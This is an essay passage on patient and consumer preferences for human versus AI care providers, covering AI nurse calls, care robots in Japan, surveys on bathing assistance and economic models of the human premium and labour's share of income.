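Trivedi and colleagues found no significant difference in quality of life between the calls and usual care. Scores were 2 points out of 100 better with the calls, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 points worse to 12 points better. The trial had recruited only 27% of its planned participants when the company supplying the calls changed hands, and the researchers had to send the remaining contacts by text message or email. They did not test the same calls from a nurse, so even a larger trial of this kind would not have measured *b*, the AI's quality advantage over a human.

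An AI can have an advantage when staff do not speak the patient's language. In one of Hippocratic AI's campaigns, 18.2% of Spanish-speaking patients agreed to take a home test for bowel cancer, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. Spanish speakers have historically had lower screening rates, so more of them may have been due for a test. Still, a Spanish-speaking patient might well prefer an AI that speaks Spanish to a nurse who does not, and prefer a Spanish-speaking nurse to both.

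People's willingness to take such calls can change with experience. Mukherjee and colleagues report that in a programme that monitored the blood pressure of 5,590 older adults, the share of calls completed rose from 46% to 62% after a single welcome call from the AI. Willingness may fade over a longer period. *Automated Remote Monitoring of Depression* (2016) followed low-income diabetes patients who received automated calls about their mood. The share who were highly willing to use the calls fell from 90% after 6 months to 60% after 18 months. Those calls were much cruder than today's, and patients may have tired of the same questions. Most studies of AI nurses have been too short to detect such a decline.

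### Monitoring older people who live alone

In South Korea, public institutions use an AI phone service called CLOVA CareCall to check on older people who live alone. It had about 30,000 users at 140 institutions in March 2025, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. After staff register a person on a website, the AI phones that person regularly to ask about their health and safety, and sends the staff a report.

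The number of users is weak evidence of whether they would rather hear from a person, because they did not sign themselves up and the alternative may be no call at all. A human service would not be impossibly expensive, though. Giving each user one five-minute call a week would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 63 full-time staff. An institution could offer a human caller to a random sample of its users and count how many switched.

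People seem to object least to machines that monitor them or give them reminders. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reports, in its review of earlier research, that people accept robots that give medication reminders, measure blood pressure or call for help after a fall. They are much less keen on robots that touch them or keep them company.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

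Japan has more experience than most countries with robots in physical care. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 survey of hundreds of nursing homes there to study how robots affected staffing. Some robots helped staff lift residents, some helped residents walk, and others monitored or communicated with residents.

Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between prefectures to study whether robots helped homes keep staff. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a well-run home may be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff. Some prefectures planned to subsidise more robots than others, typically paying half the price up to about $1,000 per robot. The researchers argue that these plans had little to do with the condition of individual homes. If homes in the more generous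 prefectures bought more robots and also found it easier to keep staff, the robots are a likely cause.

They found that robots made it easier to retain staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. An earlier version of the paper, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses, which they thought was consistent with a lighter workload. The robots were simple by today's standards, so newer ones that can do more of the work might affect jobs differently.

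Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that when robots took over some tasks, care workers put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used restraints less, and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers. However, the same researchers report in a research brief that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more than they safely could.

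This evidence is about quality and jobs, and almost none of it is about residents' preferences. The Japanese government fixes the price of care, so a home cannot offer a discount to residents who put up with robots. Permanent-care homes are also about 97% full, so a resident who dislikes the robots would struggle to find a place elsewhere, and the home could easily fill the empty bed. The spread of robots therefore shows that managers want them, especially when they can buy them at half price.

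### Washing, dressing and embarrassment

In the most informative survey, *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 385 people aged 65 and over in Hong Kong. They asked participants to imagine a robot that could do household tasks as well as a human, and to say who should help them with each of 48 tasks. Answers ran from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot), and 3 meant no preference. The researchers also recorded how much help each person needed in daily life.

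| Task | Independent (197 people) | Partly dependent (98) | Dependent (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Walking | 2.98 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Being entertained | 2.21 | 2.22 | 2.31 |

Independent people preferred a human to help them bathe, while people who depended on others leaned towards a robot, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The question set quality equal and did not mention price, so the dependent group's average above 3 suggests that many of them have a negative human premium for bathing.

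There is reason to be careful with general polls on AI in health care, because most people who answer them are healthy and have never needed anyone to wash them. They may imagine a kind and skilful nurse, whereas someone who needs this help every day knows what it is like to undress in front of one stranger after another. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* found less aversion to care robots among people who need care.

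The Hong Kong sample left out people who were too frail to go out, because the researchers approached participants in public places. It also excluded people diagnosed with cognitive impairment. None of the participants had ever used a robot, so those who liked the idea of being bathed by one may change their minds once they try it.

Embarrassment would explain why the difference between the groups is larger for bathing than for dressing or brushing teeth. It would also explain why the dependent group still wanted a human to help with eating, which involves no nudity and is often a social occasion. But dependent people may have other reasons to prefer a robot, such as not wanting to burden a daughter or wait for a busy carer.

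Interviews support the embarrassment explanation. In *Does Humanness Matter?*, participants suggested that older people, particularly men, might feel less ashamed if a robot did intimate tasks instead of a female carer. They also mentioned older women whose carer is a young man. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, some older people and some carers thought a robot might cause less shame during washing. Participants were also more willing to accept a robot if human carers were unavailable or unpleasant. If someone chose a robot over a rough or impatient carer, the choice would reflect the difference in quality as well as a wish for privacy.

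Participants in *Towards human-centered AI and robotics to reduce hospital falls* had the opposite reaction to robots helping hospital patients use the toilet. The researchers asked them to think about technology 100 years from now and discussed a robot that could replace the nurse entirely. Only one participant saw a benefit, which was privacy. The others worried that the robot would malfunction or would not stop when a patient was in pain. These doubts are about quality, so a robot that reliably stopped might overcome some of them. However, participants were discussing patients in general, and people may value privacy more when they are the patient.

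Some older people in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* were ashamed to have a robot at home because visitors might see it as a sign that they needed care. A machine that a hospital keeps in its bathroom would avoid this problem.

### Company for people who are ill or dying

Companies that sell AI agents to hospitals are cautious about the most emotional parts of nursing. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, the company's chief executive describes a hospice-related use in which the technology gave families less emotional support than they needed. An AWS Marketplace listing for AI healthcare agents excludes hospice care and mental health disorders. Such admissions are more credible because vendors normally have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, though they may also be trying to avoid lawsuits.

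A failure like Shah's shows that the AI was not good enough for those families, but they might have accepted a better one. If a daughter wants somebody to sit with her father at night so that he isn't alone, though, even a machine that talks very well may not meet the request. She could refuse any machine for this and still welcome an AI that explained his medication.

All three groups in the Hong Kong survey, however, preferred a human to entertain them. In the field study, some people who had a robot at home described it as "a member of the family" and expected to miss it when the researchers took it away. Others doubted that it could do much about loneliness. People may like a robot more after living with it than they would expect to in a survey, although those who agree to host one are probably more open to the idea.

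### Who makes the choice

Families often choose care for older relatives. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, carers unanimously opposed robots for their relatives. If the family could not provide care, they preferred a nursing home or another service staffed by people. Many saw caring for a parent as a moral duty. The parent may feel differently. A mother who would hate for her son to bathe her might prefer a machine, even if he sees this as neglect.

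Insurers can benefit from using AI to call patients even if many patients would rather hear from a nurse. HealthDay (2025) describes a conference study in which researchers from the company Guidehealth and elsewhere used an AI voice agent to collect blood pressure readings from 2,000 patients by phone. The researchers presented the readings as a way to improve the quality ratings of Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. Better ratings bring these insurers more money.

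Hospitals often use AI for calls that staff would not otherwise have made. HealthLeaders reports that a nurse or call centre would previously have coached WellSpan's colonoscopy patients, "if at all". UC San Diego Health also uses an AI to call patients before procedures, which staff had found difficult to do consistently. Patients who welcome the AI's call may only be showing that they prefer it to no call.

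The diabetes prevention trial, in which people could ignore a referral to either an AI or a human coach, is still the closest to a fair test. A hospital could run a better one using its follow-up calls to discharged patients. It would randomly assign all patients, not just volunteers, to a first call from an AI or a nurse. Each call would begin with an offer to switch the patient to the other, and the hospital would compare the share who left the AI with the share who left the nurse. It could also vary the wait for a nurse from none to a day. If most patients asked for a nurse when one was available immediately but few would wait an hour, their quality threshold would be low.

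Washing needs a separate experiment. For several weeks, a nursing home with a bathing machine could let residents choose between the machine and an aide for each bath. If embarrassment is the main reason for choosing the machine, residents should choose it more often when the aide is a stranger or of the opposite sex. The researchers would have to ask the residents rather than their families.

### Nurses' unions, job titles and shortages

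National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, wants stricter regulation of AI in patient care. According to Sacra's *Healthcare AI as Workforce Extension*, the union warns that employers use AI to justify understaffing. In at least one contract dispute, the union got the employer to state that it did not intend to replace nursing expertise with AI.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, Susan, based on real nurses' experiences. It comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Susan deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift and spends much of it correcting their output. One patient throws a shoe at an AI nurse's screen because it can't understand his accent and he wants to talk to a human. The scene illustrates how a bad system can lead a patient to demand a person,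 but it isn't evidence of how common this is.

Some states now reserve the title of nurse for humans. Oregon's House Bill 2748, passed in 2025, bars AI from using titles such as "registered nurse". California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI companies from using terms that imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice. These laws stop companies from using a nurse's title to gain patients' trust, but a hospital can still give a nurse's phone calls to an AI under another name. Shah already refuses to call his company's agent a nurse, so a ban on the title would have little effect on the company.

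The laws could also make research on preferences more reliable. A patient who accepts a call from an "AI nurse" may assume that a qualified nurse is supervising it. If the same patient accepts a call from an "automated assistant", that is better evidence that the patient is willing to use AI.

Companies and hospitals reply that there are too few nurses. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* states that its agents "never replace" clinical teams and pass patients to a licensed nurse when necessary. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why a health system is launching a generative AI ‘agent’*, WellSpan's chief nursing executive, Kasey Paulus, argues that the agent helps relieve workforce shortages. Japan's shortage is especially severe, and officials project a shortfall of 570,000 care workers by 2040. But care workers there earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage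 was 902 yen, so low pay may explain part of the shortage.

Both sides could cite WellSpan's call centres. The AI's weekly talk time equals the work of 28 full-time staff, and the centres now handle twice as many calls without hiring anyone. The AI relieved a shortage if WellSpan could not have found those 28 people, but if it could have found them at a higher wage, the AI also replaced jobs that WellSpan might have created.

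## Economic theory on demand for human providers when machines are as good

If an AI does a job as well as a person, its quality advantage *b* is zero and the choice rule reduces to *s* > *h*. The customer picks the AI if it saves more money than the human premium. The amount of human work in that service then depends on how much extra customers will pay for a person and on the lowest wage workers will accept.

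### Positive, zero and negative premiums

Suppose an AI therapy session costs $2 and is as good as a session with a human therapist. A client willing to pay a $60 premium for a human would pay a therapist up to $62. If therapists won't work for less than $80 a session, this client will use the AI despite preferring a human. Only clients with a premium above $78 will still hire therapists.

The number of jobs therefore depends on how many people have a large premium, not on the average premium. If 90 clients in 100 have no premium and the other 10 would pay $200 extra, the average is $20 and ten people still see a human therapist, whereas if all 100 would pay $50 extra, the average is higher but nobody sees one.

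If customers won't pay a premium for a human, they choose whichever provider is cheaper. Albrecht points out in *You are not a horse* that if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage leads to AI doing all the work. People could keep such a job only by matching the AI's price. In Tannenbaum's sales experiment, an AI conversation cost the company $0.06, so a person who handles ten conversations an hour would have to work for $0.60 an hour.

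People may still find work because computing power is limited too. If an hour of computing can produce either medical research worth $100 or 20 phone calls, each call costs $5 in lost research, and a company would do better to pay a person $3 a call. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes a related argument. He thinks companies may never automate much of today's work because it contributes too little to growth to justify the computing power (Fortune, 2026). This could preserve jobs even where customers don't care whether a person does the work, though they might not pay well. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same call would cost 50 cents and the person could no longer charge $3.

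A negative premium is worse for workers. A client with a premium of −$15, like the one with the gambling debt, will choose the $2 AI even if the human adviser is free, so no wage cut can win this client back. A profession that loses such work to AI can still keep its other work.

### Why Imas expects more work for nurses and therapists

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects the human premium to be positive in much of the economy and to matter more as people get richer. He reasons that automation makes goods cheaper, which raises real incomes, and that richer households spend a larger share of their money on services in which the human is part of the value. Companies can't automate these services without removing what customers are paying for, so they stay expensive while other things get cheaper, and spending and jobs shift toward them. Imas calls these services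 the relational sector and names nurses, therapists, teachers and childcare workers among its lasting jobs.

For example, suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on goods that AI can make and $10,000 on human services. If AI cuts the price of the goods by three-quarters, the household can buy the same goods for $10,000 and has $30,000 left over. If it splits that evenly between more goods and human services, its spending on human services rises from $10,000 to $25,000, or from 20% to 50% of its budget.

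A similar shift happened in farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, although Americans eat no less. Machines made food cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. Imas cites estimates that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors and that changes in relative prices explain the rest.

Imas also points to how rich Americans spend. In 2022, the top fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. This shows that demand for these services grows with income, but not that demand for the human part does, because a rich family may choose an expensive restaurant for its food or its view. These families also couldn't choose an equally good service without people, so we can learn little about *h* from their spending.

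The example also assumes that the household keeps its income. If its earners lose their jobs and it has only $15,000 a year, it can still buy the same goods for $10,000, but it has just $5,000 left for human services, half of what it spent before. Cheap goods create jobs for nurses only if the people who want nursing can pay for it or someone else does. In a model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), labour's share of national income rises when public services take a larger share of spending, because those services use more labour. Where the state pays for care, the number of nurses may depend more on voters and budgets than on how much patients would pay for a human nurse.

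### What art prints can tell us about nursing

In the experiments on exclusivity behind Imas and Madarász (2024), *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, people would pay more for a good when more people were barred from buying it. Imas reports that willingness to pay roughly doubled, even though the good was identical and buyers could not show off because they were anonymous.

Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical art prints described as involving AI to different degrees. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to the value of AI-made art. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing AI work as something that could always be reproduced, however few copies exist.

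These percentages measure how much more a print is worth when it is the only copy, not how much more people would pay for a human's print than an AI's. If people would pay $100 for one of many copies regardless of who made it, the only copy would be worth $144 if a human made it and $121 if an AI did. The human premium would be zero for the common print and $23 for the unique one. But if the AI's common print were worth $130 and the human's still $100, the AI's unique print would be worth about $157, and the premium would be negative for both. Without the starting prices, we can't tell whether people preferred the human's print or the AI's.

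Exclusivity probably also matters little in nursing. A patient who wants a nurse at the bedside doesn't usually want other patients to go without one. And a service that millions of nurses provide to everyone isn't exclusive, so the desire for exclusivity could support a few celebrity therapists more easily than a large profession.

Other research suggests the premium depends on what the product is for. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni in which participants preferred machine-made lenses for their glasses but overwhelmingly wanted human-made frames, which they saw as a way to look distinctive. Participants also preferred a human to apply and to remove a tattoo, even though the researchers promised identical results, but they were much more open to a robot for the removal. Tattoo removal is a clinical procedure, so it is a better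 guide to nursing than an art print is. The removal result suggests a smaller but still positive premium, at least when nobody has to pay for it.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment with 654 participants and real incentives. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, reports their conclusion that many consumers who believe in the value of human labour seem unwilling to pay for it. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers would not pay extra for human-designed games either, but the researchers note that buyers might care more if they knew the producer. Patients get to know their nurse or therapist, so the games result may be no better as evidence about nursing than the art prints.

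### Jobs that survived automation

In the February 2026 essay *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Adam Ozimek looks to history for evidence of a human premium. He argues that many jobs survive even though the technology to automate them has existed for years, but concedes that some did not.

| Job | What could replace it | What happened in the United States |
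|---|---|---|
| Musician | Player piano (1895), recordings | Over 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850 |
| Waiter | Ordering tablets (from 2013) | 1.9 million remain, slightly below the peak |
| Travel agent | Booking websites | 67,500 remain |
| Cinema musician | Films with recorded sound (from 1927) | The job disappeared |
| Furniture maker | Factories | Some craft work survives, but factories make most furniture |

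The growth in the number of musicians looks less reassuring when adjusted for population. A reader commenting on the essay points out that since 1900 the US population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person.

Waiters are also weak evidence that customers prefer human providers, because restaurants may keep them for the parts of the job a machine can't do. A tablet can take an order and a payment, but it can't serve the food. Bar pianists are better evidence, since some bars still pay for one even though recordings are cheap and often better played.

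Cinemas dropped their musicians while bars kept some of theirs, perhaps because cinema audiences came for the film, which the music only accompanied. Watching someone play is part of an evening at a bar. By that logic, a phone agent who corrects a bill is like a cinema pianist, while a therapist whose client wants to be heard by another person is like a bar pianist.

Ozimek agrees with Imas that people want more of the human touch as they get richer, and notes that expensive restaurants use fewer tablets and more staff. If AI leaves many workers with low pay, he would redistribute some of the gains and subsidise wages. A subsidy can create jobs even when customers will pay only a small premium for a human. In the therapy example, a client who would pay $62 and a therapist who needs $80 could agree on a session if the government added $18.

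### Preference and moral limits

The economist Daniel Susskind gives two reasons why people might keep a task for humans. Preference limits arise because customers like having a person do it. They may admire human skill, as chess fans do, or want someone to share their feelings. Moral limits arise because people think a human ought to do it, as many believe about sentencing criminals or making life-or-death medical decisions.

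A preference for human therapists protects their jobs only if clients will pay for it. A moral limit on using AI can protect those jobs even when clients would rather have an AI, because voters can turn the limit into law, as Illinois did. The occupations that Friis and Riley's respondents considered off limits to AI may have this kind of protection too.

Susskind doubts that either limit is secure. He thinks it unlikely that people will always prefer a human doctor no matter how good AI diagnosis becomes, so he expects most preferences for humans to end once AI is good enough. A moral limit can hold at any level of quality, but only if the people who support it don't care about results. Someone who wants human judges because they make fewer mistakes has no reason to keep them once an AI makes fewer.

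Susskind sees a stronger barrier to AI in emotional support. AI can recognise what a person feels, but he thinks it can't share the feeling unless it becomes conscious. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that labelling a reply as human raised its rating mainly when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern.

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, gives a reason why nurses might keep their jobs even if patients have no human premium. He argues that some skills, such as noticing what a patient's posture reveals before anyone speaks, come only from living through situations, and that AI can't learn them from records. In his data on 746 occupations, registered nurses score high on both exposure to AI and work with people. But this reason depends on *b* staying negative for some tasks, so it no longer applies if machines become as good as nurses.

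### How a mild taste for human work could dominate the economy

In standard economic models, full automation drives labour's share of income towards zero, because machines can do everything and there are far more of them. In March 2026, the economist Philip Trammell showed in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could reverse this result. He supposes that people's satisfaction is

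10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*),

where *K* is machine output per person and *L* is human labour. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and humans at most 1, so people can live very well without any human services. But each extra unit of machine output adds less than the one before, and machines can multiply while the number of people stays about the same.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10*e*^−*K* for machine output and *e*^−*L* for labour. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the income that goes to machines and to workers. With *L* fixed at 1, labour's share changes with *K* as follows.

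| Machine output *K* | Value of one more unit of machine output | Value of one more unit of labour | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

At *K* = 5, for example, machines earn 5 × 0.067 = 0.34 and workers earn 0.37, which is 52% of the total. At *K* = 10, people have so much machine output that they will pay almost nothing for more, and nearly all income goes to workers. Yet human services provide only about 6% of people's satisfaction. Labour's share can be large even if people value human services very little, as long as they value an additional machine-made good even less.

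Labour is also a luxury in this model, as Imas expects. Trammell calculates that, at the prices for *K* = 5, a person with less than 38% of the average budget would buy only machine output, while a very rich person would spend about five-sixths of their budget on human services. If therapy worked this way, poor people would use an AI and rich people would see a therapist, even if everyone had the same tastes.

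The result depends on people running out of other things to want. Trammell doesn't believe this will happen and thinks labour's share will probably fall in the long run.

### The cost of time

His most important objection for these four services is that time with a human is time away from something else. Everyone has 24 hours a day, however rich they are. Let *L* now be the share of a person's time spent on a human service, and *N* the quality of what machines offer. Satisfaction becomes

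(1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − *e*^−*K*) + *L*.

A full day with humans is worth 1, and a full day with machines is worth *N*(1 − *e*^−*K*), or about 0.993*N* when *K* = 5. If *N* is 0.5, the machine day is worth about 0.5, so people spend all their time with humans. If *N* is 2, it is worth about 1.99, and any time with a human leaves people worse off. The price of the human service isn't in the formula, so people would refuse it even if it were free.

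As an example, Trammell argues that rich people who prefer Waymo to Uber would not take an Uber even if it were free, just as most people would not go back to riding horses. San Francisco fares from spring 2025 show only that riders who chose Waymo valued it at least $4.85 more per ride. To choose a Waymo over a free Uber, they would have to value it at least $20.43 more, which is the full Waymo fare.

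A trip takes about as long without a driver as with one, and Waymo's passengers usually wait longer to be picked up. They may still make better use of the travel time, if being alone makes it easier to work, sleep or make a private call.

An hour of therapy likewise takes an hour whether the therapist is a human or an AI. Seeing a human adds travel and a fixed appointment, but these are minor drawbacks if the session is worth more. The time argument is more convincing when the human service competes with a different activity, such as an evening of exceptionally good entertainment. It is least convincing for people with time to spare. A lonely nursing home resident may give up very little by talking to an aide for an hour, and could watch a film with the aide.

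### New products and labour's share

Trammell also expects AI to invent things that people want more than human services. He compares labour to Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Nobody could make unlimited copies of Coke, but its share fell because companies kept inventing other drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses and cheese and spend all their extra money on singers, without foreseeing inventions such as cars and smartphones.

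Imas replies that singers are too narrow an example, since care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. This is a fair objection, but most of those people do things that no machine can yet do, so their number doesn't show how large the relational sector would be if customers hired humans only because they preferred them to machines.

The two economists disagree less about labour's share than this suggests. Imas accepts that it may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Both cite Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services. Yet labour's share has fallen as the United States has grown richer, because new technology has made capital more useful. Trammell takes this to mean that technology can outweigh the taste for human work, while Imas concludes that the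 taste is real even if labour's share falls.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share drops from 60% to 12%, total pay doubles. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites a model by Ray and Mookherjee in which labour's share goes to zero while real wages rise without limit. Workers would be better off than today but own a tiny part of a very rich economy. Pay could also fall, and Trammell thinks even zero wages are possible if people no longer want to spend time on human services.

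### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

Imas's argument depends on people continuing to pay a premium for human work as AI improves. It doesn't rely on driving, which offers it little support, since many San Franciscans pay extra for a car without a driver. *Someday we will all be artists* contrasts art with truck driving, where he expects AI to have a very different effect.

Emotional support is a better test, and the results are mixed. Wenger and colleagues found that how much better the AI was made little difference to participants' choices, and Zhao found that the label effect was no smaller with a newer model. Both results suggest that better writing alone won't remove the premium. But Shi and colleagues' experiment, which involved a month of personal conversations, suggests that the premium may shrink as people get used to AI.

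His argument also requires the premium to keep its value as incomes rise, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Upper-income Americans are more optimistic about medical AI than lower-income Americans, and people with graduate degrees are more likely to have ridden in a driverless car. Neither fact measures *h*, though both seem to count against his argument. Richer people may know more about the technology or live where Waymo operates. Researchers could measure *h* by selling the same sympathetic reply to richer and poorer people under both human and AI labels.

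Trammell's argument requires machines to become so much better than humans that people would turn down a human provider even for free. Waymo's higher fares don't show that riders choose it because their time has become more valuable. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, 40% of participants would wait for a human reply, but this is only weak evidence against Trammell's argument because people can do other things while they wait.

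Nobody seems to have tested Trammell's claim directly. Uber could offer free rides with a human driver to a random sample of regular Waymo customers and count how many still paid for a Waymo. Researchers could also offer chatbot users free therapy with a human therapist, at home and at any hour. If most people accepted these offers today, researchers would have to repeat the experiments as AI improved, because Trammell's prediction is about machines far better than today's.
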